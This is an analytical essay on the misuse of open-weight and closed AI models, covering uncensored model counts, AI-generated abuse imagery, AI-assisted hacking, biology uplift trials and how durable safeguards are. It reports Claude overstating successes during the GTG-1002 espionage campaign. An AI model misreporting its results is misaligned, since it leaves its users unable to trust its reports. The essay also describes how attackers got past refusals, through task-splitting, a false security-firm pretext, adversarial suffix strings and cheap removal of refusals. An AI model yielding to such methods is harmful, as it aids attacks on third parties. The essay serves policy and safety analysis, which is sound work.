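Lin and colleagues searched for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models, and had found 17,104 candidates by July 2025. That was too many to install and test, so they trained a program on 2,436 labelled models to classify each candidate by its description and the models it was built from. For instance, a model built from an uncensored one and trained on a collection of toxic texts was probably uncensored too. The team then tested 84 of the models that the program had picked out, and all were uncensored.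 Given 55 harmful requests, these models answered 69% on average, compared with 23% for models with safeguards.

10a Labs also began with a keyword search, which produced 17,727 candidate pages, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort them. 10a Labs counted a model as an original only if somebody had deliberately removed its safeguards. Compressed copies, which are smaller versions that run on ordinary computers, went into a separate category, as did merges, which blend several models into one.

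| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Models published | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| All uncensored models | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Everything else, including merges | 2,951 | 4,018 |

With copies included, the two totals are within about 5% of each other. Some of the remaining difference comes from the dates and some from the definitions. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which people had downloaded almost 20 million times. Many developers build harmless products from that model, so its downloads are very weak evidence of crime. 10a Labs used a narrower definition, but no human checked GPT-5's sorting, and its error rate is unknown.

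Production seems to be rising. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals published per month before November 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards, once the work had become easier to automate.

Both teams also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for applications that use these models. Lin and colleagues found 229 and judged most benign and 14 malicious, all 14 for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs found 1,643 and classed 411, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. Again, the difference is a poor measure of growth, because the teams used different methods. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of models and had two security professionals read the results. 10a Labs also searched for application keywords and topic tags, counted programs that merely recommend an uncensored model, and relied on automatic sorting. The dates in 10a Labs' own data are better evidence of growth,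 showing that programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

Both studies define "malicious" broadly. 10a Labs applied the word to programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and to programs whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It found nine programs dedicated to generating malware. It called the other three quarters of the programs ambiguous, because novelists as well as fraudsters can use a chatbot that never refuses. Lin and colleagues counted sexual role-play as malicious, though much of it is legal between adults.

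Besides the GitHub programs, Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that run on uncensored models, 37 of which offer sexual role-play. One of these, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and reportedly hosted role-play scenarios about child sexual abuse. It had begun to remove them, but users kept finding ways around its rules. Its expensive subscriptions also included OpenAI's closed GPT-4, so a single website can offer both open and closed models.

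Neither study counted victims. A malware generator on GitHub may never have infected a computer, and 10a Labs' 1,643 applications had an average of only seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Lin and colleagues found that 32 of 16,106 listings from three underground forums concerned uncensored models. That suggests modest interest among the criminals who use those forums, though people who already know how to run a model don't need to advertise it.

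### Sexual images

Images leave better evidence, because the picture itself is the harm and investigators can find it without access to the computer that made it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts judged that 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 showed realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

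IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the overall rise at only 14%. Since almost everything found in 2024 was a still image, stills must have dropped by roughly a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) shows stills rising again, with IWF's newest count at 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

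AI material is still a small part of the problem. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of these, 491 (fewer than one in 600) contained realistic AI imagery, up from 193 the year before, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover many images, so the number of images may not rise or fall with the number of reports.

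These totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Children provide a separate indication through Report Remove, a British service that gets intimate images of them taken offline. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the children believed at least some of the imagery was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes will have been made with ordinary photo editing.

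Open models account for a large share of this harm. IWF calls them "the tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them offline without moderation and adapt them to particular children. In December 2025, IWF's analysts found 202 customised models on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims or child actors. Offenders have made such models of a woman IWF calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. The models are free to download.

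The same offenders often distrust hosted models. IWF has seen them warn one another against Grok Imagine, an image and video generator that runs on xAI's servers, because xAI might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted models for this purpose. The threat of being traced therefore deters some people from using hosted models, but they go on making the images with open ones.

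The largest recorded burst of sexualised images came from a closed model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

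The 23,000 and IWF's 8,029 measure different things. The Center's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear, while IWF counts only images that its analysts have checked against British criminal law. Grok's output still shows how much harm a hosted model can do when its operator permits it. Anyone on X could type a request under a stranger's photograph without downloading a model or learning how to run one, and the stranger's friends and colleagues could see the result.

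The same case shows that an operator can add restrictions after its model has been misused. In January xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It acted only after a public outcry and threats from several governments, and by then the images had spread.

IWF's analysts also found sexual images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. According to IWF, one user had then used another company's AI tool to make more severe material. Some offenders evidently use hosted services despite the forums' caution about them.

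### Hacking and espionage

The most detailed account of an AI-assisted cyberattack concerns a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

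The hackers divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, so that Claude wouldn't refuse. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also reported successes it hadn't had, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

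Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated it for ten days. It banned the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. Some security researchers complained that it published none of the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account, so the 80 to 90% figure remains the company's own estimate.

Anthropic had described a similar case before GTG-1002, in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it secret.

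OpenAI's reports describe more propaganda and fraud. Between February 2024, when it began publishing such cases, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks. It concluded that most of them used AI to do familiar things faster. In February 2026 it described a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

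Google sees similar use of its closed Gemini models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea treat language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims, and that Google has shut down repeated attempts to misuse Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes malware families that use Gemini to write parts of their code during an attack.

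Hackers have done the same with open models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, the first malware Google saw query a language model in a live operation. Russian military hackers used it in Ukraine, where it queried one of Alibaba's open Qwen models for commands to collect information about a computer and copy documents from it.

PROMPTSTEAL, however, sent its requests over the internet to a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, so a company could still have noticed the requests and blocked them. Malware that carries its own model, or finds one on the victim's computer, would avoid that weakness. In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware that ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b locally, weeks after OpenAI had published the model. The program, PromptLock, turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, so it showed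 that the approach could work but shouldn't be counted as a crime.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a shift from isolated experiments to the "industrial-scale" use of generative models in attacks. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a summary by a member of Google's team, reports the first case in which the team believes a criminal used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Attack code may not reveal which model helped to write it, so investigators may never find out whether the model was open or closed unless the criminal's requests went through an operator with good records.

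### What operators see and what they miss

Hackers may mostly use closed models, as these reports suggest, since closed models are more capable and have far more users. But the reports would look much the same if they didn't. Suppose that criminals commit 1,000 frauds with a closed model and 1,000 with open ones (all these numbers are invented). The closed model's operator detects 300 and publicly describes 20 of them. Investigators trace five of the 1,000 frauds committed with open models to the model used. The public record then contains four times as many frauds with closed models as with open ones, although the true numbers are equal.

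The bias is weaker for images, which surface wherever people share them. But IWF warns that it sees only part of the problem with images too, because offenders keep models and images on their own devices or exchange them through encrypted networks. A file sometimes contains the name of the model that made it, but offenders often remove that information.

Operators also miss a lot of misuse. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only after some of the intrusions had succeeded, and a skilled attacker who spreads requests over many accounts may never attract attention. Operators also choose what to publish. Reporting a foiled attack is good publicity for the company's vigilance, and perhaps for the power of its model, while attacks the company overlooked can't appear in its reports. OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, but that was an accident, with no malicious customer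 behind it.

So the record can't show which kind of model criminals use more, let alone which kind adds more risk beyond what criminals could do anyway. It does show that both kinds have helped people do serious harm. It also shows an advantage of hosting. When Anthropic discovered the espionage, it could reconstruct what the hackers had asked for, cut them off and warn their targets. If GTG-1002 had run an open model on its own computers, the victims would have had to discover the attack themselves.

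Companies that host open models also have this advantage if they choose to use it. 10a Labs describes one host, Venice.ai, that commissioned an uncensored version of an open model made by the French developer Mistral and sells access to it. The model reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Someone banned from Claude can rent such a model without owning special hardware.

A banned user may be able to keep using the same model through other accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers for distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A ban barely hinders a group with that much money and patience, but an amateur may give up or settle for a worse model.

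How much worse that model would be depends on when the attack happens. When GTG-1002 attacked in September 2025, switching to an open model would probably have made it much less capable. By mid-2026 it could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which had performed as well in AISI's simulated attack as a Claude model newer than the one GTG-1002 had used. None of the cases above is a comparable campaign run with an open model on the attackers' own machines. That is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, because the victims might notice the intrusion without learning that AI was involved.

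Removing a model from a sharing platform has similar limits. One account that had posted 936 compressed copies of uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but versions of those models remain available elsewhere. Just three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so platforms might at least slow the spread of new models by acting against the few accounts that do most of the copying. They couldn't do that by pursuing more than a thousand original producers one by one.

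### Frequent harms and hypothetical ones

Sexual images of real people are the best-documented harm, with strong evidence for both open and closed models. Operators' reports suggest that fraud, propaganda and help with ordinary hacking are also common, although nobody knows what share of this misuse happens on open models. Attacks in which AI carries out most of the work have been rarer. Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first reported case of its kind, but Google's description of industrial-scale use suggests that such attacks may soon become more common.

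Mass-casualty attacks using AI remain hypothetical, and none of these reports describes a biological attack that an open or closed model made possible. The lack of such reports is stronger evidence than a lack of fraud reports would be, because the world would notice a deliberate pandemic even if nobody saw the attacker's computer. But failed attempts and early preparations could stay hidden, and we can learn little from a few years without an attack if one might happen only once in several decades.

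## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Records of misuse leave out attacks that failed because somebody had already fixed the weakness. Supporters of open weights expect many such failures, usually reasoning from the history of open-source software. Most of the world's computers, including most phones and web servers, run on Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and change. As Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma recount in *Open-Access AI* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has used the comparison with open-source software to argue that open models are safer than closed ones.

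When code is public, thousands of programmers can look for mistakes in it, and many of those who find one can also repair it. Keeping code secret protects it less than it may seem to, because attackers can find flaws without reading the code, and fewer defenders are looking for them.

Applied to AI, this argument conflates two claims. One is about flaws in the model, such as a bias or a way around its refusals, which outsiders might find and fix. The other is about everything people can attack or protect with a model's help, such as browsers, bank accounts and public health. Wide access could easily help outsiders find a model's flaws while harming public health.

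### Lessons from other fields

In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2, AI researchers were borrowing arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of the model, and one of them pointed out that people who find a software flaw often delay publishing it by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether such lessons apply to AI.

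"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" compares how publication helps attackers and defenders. Either side gains little if it would have got the knowledge anyway or lacks the skill to use it. But defenders also need an effective remedy to exist, enough people to work on it, and an easy way to get it to everyone at risk.

Software flaws do well on this test. Attackers often discover them independently, and programmers can usually write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

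Publishing a weakness helps defenders less with locks than with software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He came from computer security, where people expect researchers to publish weaknesses, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Building owners could only fix the problem by replacing the whole lock system. Openness helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

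Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because so much of it exploits social habits. For example, criminals had already phoned a company using a synthetic copy of its chief executive's voice. People trust familiar voices for good reasons, and no software update can remove that habit. A program that detects synthetic voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor phone calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people.

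Publishing a detector can even help attackers. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered out the articles that their own detector caught and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect. People shown in fake sexual images also gain no protection from being able to download the model that made the images.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and in more cases than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, so the other benefits of open science might still outweigh the harm. They also rejected the argument that a risky publication is excusable because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is also the sensible question to ask about a long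 series of releases that each add a little risk.

Their test works best on one piece of knowledge at a time, but a general model contains many. The same model can check a program for security flaws, write fraudulent emails and explain virology. A developer who believes wide access favours defenders in one of these fields can't easily release the model for that field alone.

### Repairing a flawed model

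In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that outsiders will find more problems if more of them have the weights, but they are much less hopeful about what happens after those problems are found.

A programmer can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code and rewrite them. Nobody can do this reliably with a model's billions of weights. If a model has learned a prejudice from its training data, the developer may be unable to remove every trace of it from the data and train again. Some weaknesses come from the way language models work. A model that reads a web page for its user can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions an attacker has hidden in the page. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, one that behaves well in a test may still misbehave later.

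Repairs also have to reach the people who use the model. Seger and colleagues note that even with ordinary open-source software, developers who build on somebody else's code usually fail to install its updates. Model users can have less reason to update than browser users, whose updates protect them, because an update that stops a model from writing malware protects other people and takes an ability away from the user. Someone who uses an image generator to make nudes has a reason to keep the old version, and perhaps not to report its flaws.

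Nobel and colleagues add that outsiders can't improve an open-weight model in the way they improve Linux. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code that makes Linux work well on their chips, and every other user gets it too. A company that fine-tunes Meta's Llama model improves only its own copy, and has to repeat the work when Meta releases a new version. Outsiders also can't easily find out why a model behaves as it does. Nobel and colleagues give the example of some models' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, though outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the data.

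These are objections to the analogy more than to open weights. Customers of a closed model can't retrain it either, and they have to trust the operator's account of its flaws, although the operator can repair it for everyone at once. Publishing the training data would address many of Nobel and colleagues' complaints, but they suspect that withholding it also makes misuse harder.

### Hacking

A hole in a program becomes dangerous in stages. Someone finds it, and someone works out a way to break in through it, called an exploit. If the program's maker learns of the hole, its programmers write a fix, called a patch, and users install it. An attacker succeeds by having a working exploit before the victim installs the patch.

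Wide access helps defenders most with finding security holes. A program's maker has all of its code, can search it before anyone else sees the program, and doesn't have to hide. But the maker has to find every hole, because an attacker can get in through any that remain. Large companies can use closed models for this search, and some get the strongest ones through trusted-access programmes. Open weights matter more to smaller defenders, such as volunteers who maintain a free program, organisations that aren't allowed to send their code to another company, and security staff whose requests hosted models refuse.

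Suppose a model can find 100 holes in a program, given enough attempts. The program's maker uses it to find and fix 80 of them, and criminals with the same model find 30. If the two searches are independent, the maker will have fixed about 24 of the criminals' 30. The criminals can then use only about six holes against users who install every patch, instead of the 30 they would have had if the maker hadn't looked.

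Users who don't install the patches are much worse off. All 30 of the criminals' holes still work against them, and the criminals can find the other 56 holes the maker repaired by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. That gives the criminals 86 holes to use against these users, nearly three times as many as if the maker had done nothing.

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which Epoch AI reported in October, used published fixes in this way. Defenders also need a model least at the exploiting stage. Criminals need a working exploit to break in, but programmers can fix most holes without one. An exploit can still help defenders by convincing a sceptical manager that a hole is serious. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was still far behind leading closed models at exploiting. If open models close that gap, attackers will probably gain more than defenders.

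Models that write good code can also write patches, which helps defenders, though someone has to check that a patch doesn't break anything else. The models do much less to get patches installed. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a website's owner can fix it for every visitor immediately, and much downloaded software updates itself, so wide access may well favour defenders in those cases. It seems more likely to favour attackers where updates are slow or never come, as with old hospital equipment, factory controls, and programs whose makers have gone out of business. Fraud by email or telephone is even harder to patch because it exploits weaknesses in people.

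Shevlane and Dafoe also say that a publication most helps people with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to have produced it. Published weights also help people who couldn't afford to train a model. In hacking, this description fits both professional criminals and small security firms. It fits amateurs less well, because many of them would struggle to use a large model effectively, and state teams less well, because they have their own experts.

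Much depends on who gets the model first. If the criminals in the example receive it six months after the maker, most users will have installed the 80 patches by then, and the list of repaired holes will be of little use. This is an argument for delaying a release, not for withholding the weights forever. The signatories of the July letter are right that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and once criminals have such a model, keeping it from defenders makes matters worse. But their argument doesn't show that both sides should get it on the same day.

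### Biology

Amodei fears that attackers would gain more than defenders in biology, because defences take years to roll out. An AI model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it on volunteers, manufacture it and inject it into much of the world's population. For some viruses, a vaccine may not be possible. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which decades of research have not produced one.

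The organisations that could make a vaccine are also fairly few and easy to identify, so a developer could give them a powerful model without giving it to everybody. A public release would then add less to the defence, though it could still help the many ordinary researchers whose work is useful against disease. Some of them have trouble with closed models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a question about analysing clinical samples that Claude Opus 5.5 refused and several open models answered.

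Amodei also worries about who could carry out an attack. Few people now have both the desire to kill large numbers of strangers and the training to do it with a virus. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he fears that AI will give expert help to "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that one of them will eventually use it. He was writing about rented models. An open model would have no operator to notice what the person was asking.

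Critics of this argument say that information was never the main obstacle. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Someone has to understand why a delicate experiment failed and what to change, which textbooks don't teach. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy, quoted in a Greek report on a New York Times analysis (Enikos.gr, *New York Times*), thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that models designed specifically for biological research could change this.

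An attacker also needs materials and equipment. Governments can restrict these regardless of who has the model weights, and the United States introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire. But materials are a weaker barrier than they used to be. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) cites reporting that people can buy synthetic DNA commercially and pay outside laboratories to do parts of the work, with chatbots helping to coordinate the steps. Even so, experts said an attack would take far more skill than following a chatbot's instructions.

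### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners this practical skill. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

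Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions or guidance on which materials to use, and the stock list included things they didn't need. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

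Hardly anybody completed all three tasks, with or without AI.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The AI users did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was one person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

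Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore not proof that AI doesn't help beginners.

The other results point to a modest benefit. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI users were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis chosen after the fact is less reliable than one planned in advance, but this one makes a very large benefit from the mid-2025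 AI models look unlikely.

The models were less useful than participants had expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and AI users' confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. About 40% of AI users never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, so more experienced users might have benefited more.

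The setting also made the work easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the project into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A terrorist would have to arrange all of that and then connect the steps, but he could take longer than eight weeks, find a partner, or hire someone.

The internet group's results are some evidence against relying on practical skill as a barrier. Five of the 76 beginners completed the core tasks without any AI, and more than half learned to grow cells, which experts had thought would be hard to learn without a teacher.

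### What has changed since the trial

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived more than halfway through. By November 2026 all of them were more than a year old, and newer models may have different weaknesses.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. In the DNA task, for example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, also complained to Hindustan Times about quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

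Better advice from the next generation of models wouldn't help beginners much if their only problem was poor laboratory technique, but it could remove an obstacle if bad advice caused many of their failures. Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that the advice improved, but only another trial could show how much more often beginners would succeed with it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never a good defence against them.

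AI models already give beginners a large benefit on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without much biology experience difficult questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only 57 people took part, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and most of the models dated from mid-2025.

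The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. On SecureBio's test of practical virology, Hindustan Times reports scores of 22% for experts, 28% for beginners with AI, and between 55% and 61% for the latest models alone. Beginners seem to miss much of the available help by asking the wrong questions or rejecting good answers. They may get better at using the models, and future models may take less skill to use.

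The gap between the two experiments suggests that planning has become much easier for beginners, while laboratory work has become only a little easier. An attack requires both, so the harder one limits the danger. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold benefit. This is an informed guess, but it gives a rough threshold for alarm, and the 2025 result was well below it.

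The laboratory trial used closed models with the operators' safety classifiers switched off, so participants had something close to what a person could get from an open model of equal ability. Open models have since caught up with o3, at least in general ability. The trial is therefore moderately reassuring about open models at the level of early 2026. It provides much less evidence about stronger ones, which could not be withdrawn once public, even if a later trial gave a worrying result.

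Biology still looks like the field where wide access favours attackers most. The replies to Amodei give reasons to think that attacks will remain difficult for now, but vaccines are still slow to develop. The defensive work under way also doesn't depend much on open weights. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, and Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its models.

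### What researchers can learn from the weights

Open weights could also help defenders indirectly, by letting outsiders study how to make models safer. Much of this research doesn't need open weights. For example, anyone can test how a hosted model answers questions by sending it some. Seger and colleagues say other work needs deeper access, particularly alignment research that involves training the model further and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations.

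Their best example is a 2023 experiment in which researchers looked for strings of characters that would make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. Because they had the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, a program could calculate how changes to a string affected how likely the model was to comply, and improve the string automatically. With an ordinary hosted model, they could only have tried strings and looked at the answers. The finished strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers didn't have.

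The experiment exposed a shared weakness that operators of closed models needed to know about, but it also gave attackers a method for producing unlimited numbers of these strings. Those operators could add filters against the strings, but nobody could add them to the copies of Vicuna and Llama already on people's computers.

People with access to Llama's weights also learned how easily its trained refusals could be removed. A modified version called badLlama had all its original safeguards stripped out, and Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing such safeguards at less than $200. People who could only chat with Llama might have thought it fairly safe because it refused so many requests. Knowing how little it costs to remove those refusals helps anyone deciding whether to publish a model, although part of the value of this knowledge is that it warns people about a danger that publication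 creates.

Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Any laboratory with enough money can repeat OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss and retrain the rival open models that OpenAI tested only in their published form. Outsiders can retrain o3 only if OpenAI agrees.

But the two biology experiments show how much people can learn from closed models when the operators cooperate. Hong and colleagues needed models without classifiers, but they did not need the weights. The weakness of this arrangement is that the operator chooses whom to help. Researchers without its help may get the same refusals as everyone else, as SaferAI did.

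Seger and colleagues suggest getting some of the benefit without a public release by, for example, letting approved researchers download a model or fine-tune it through a special interface. They also discuss rewarding members of the public who report problems. When OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but few discoveries that its own testers hadn't already made. This is weak evidence against the idea that having more people look for problems always uncovers more of them, though the participants could see only the model's answers.

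Computing power also limits research on the largest open models. Few university groups can run a model as large as Kimi K3, let alone retrain it. But researchers don't always need the largest models. Vicuna-7B was small even in 2023, and the strings that researchers developed on it and Llama 2 worked on much more capable systems. Publishing models well behind the frontier therefore probably provides a good part of the benefit to safety research at a lower risk. It can't provide all of it, because the abilities and problems that outsiders most need to examine appear only in more capable models.

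## Can a model be released openly and still be hard to misuse?

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals. Training a model to refuse leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so researchers have looked for ways to keep that knowledge out altogether or make it hard to put back.

These methods can't offer complete protection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can only hope to make the retraining require more money, skill or data than most attackers have.

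### Filtering the training data

The simplest defence is to delete dangerous material from the text before training a model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

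The filter first searched every document for technical terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest version removed any document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. A gentler version, which the team used only for the last part, sent suspicious documents to a small classifier that restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

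The team used a public multiple-choice quiz on related but fairly harmless biology as a substitute for testing whether the models could help build a weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

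The team then attacked its own models by training them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights), more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly broke the safeguards added after training. Many honest customers fine-tune models for their own purposes and could disable such a safeguard by accident.

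Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that the user supplies. When the team put a summary of the relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

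O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may not add much. That is convincing for a single summary, but less so for a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model without background knowledge might also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

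The models in the experiment were also small and weak even for their size, and the team had not trained them to hold a conversation or carry out tasks. The results show that filtering can keep a model from learning a body of facts, but not how much less useful a filtered frontier model would be to a terrorist.

### What it costs to undo a filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 10,000-step retraining run costs about $50 and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as the point at which the lost knowledge has returned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report it as the longest attack they tried. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a person of ordinary means could afford it.

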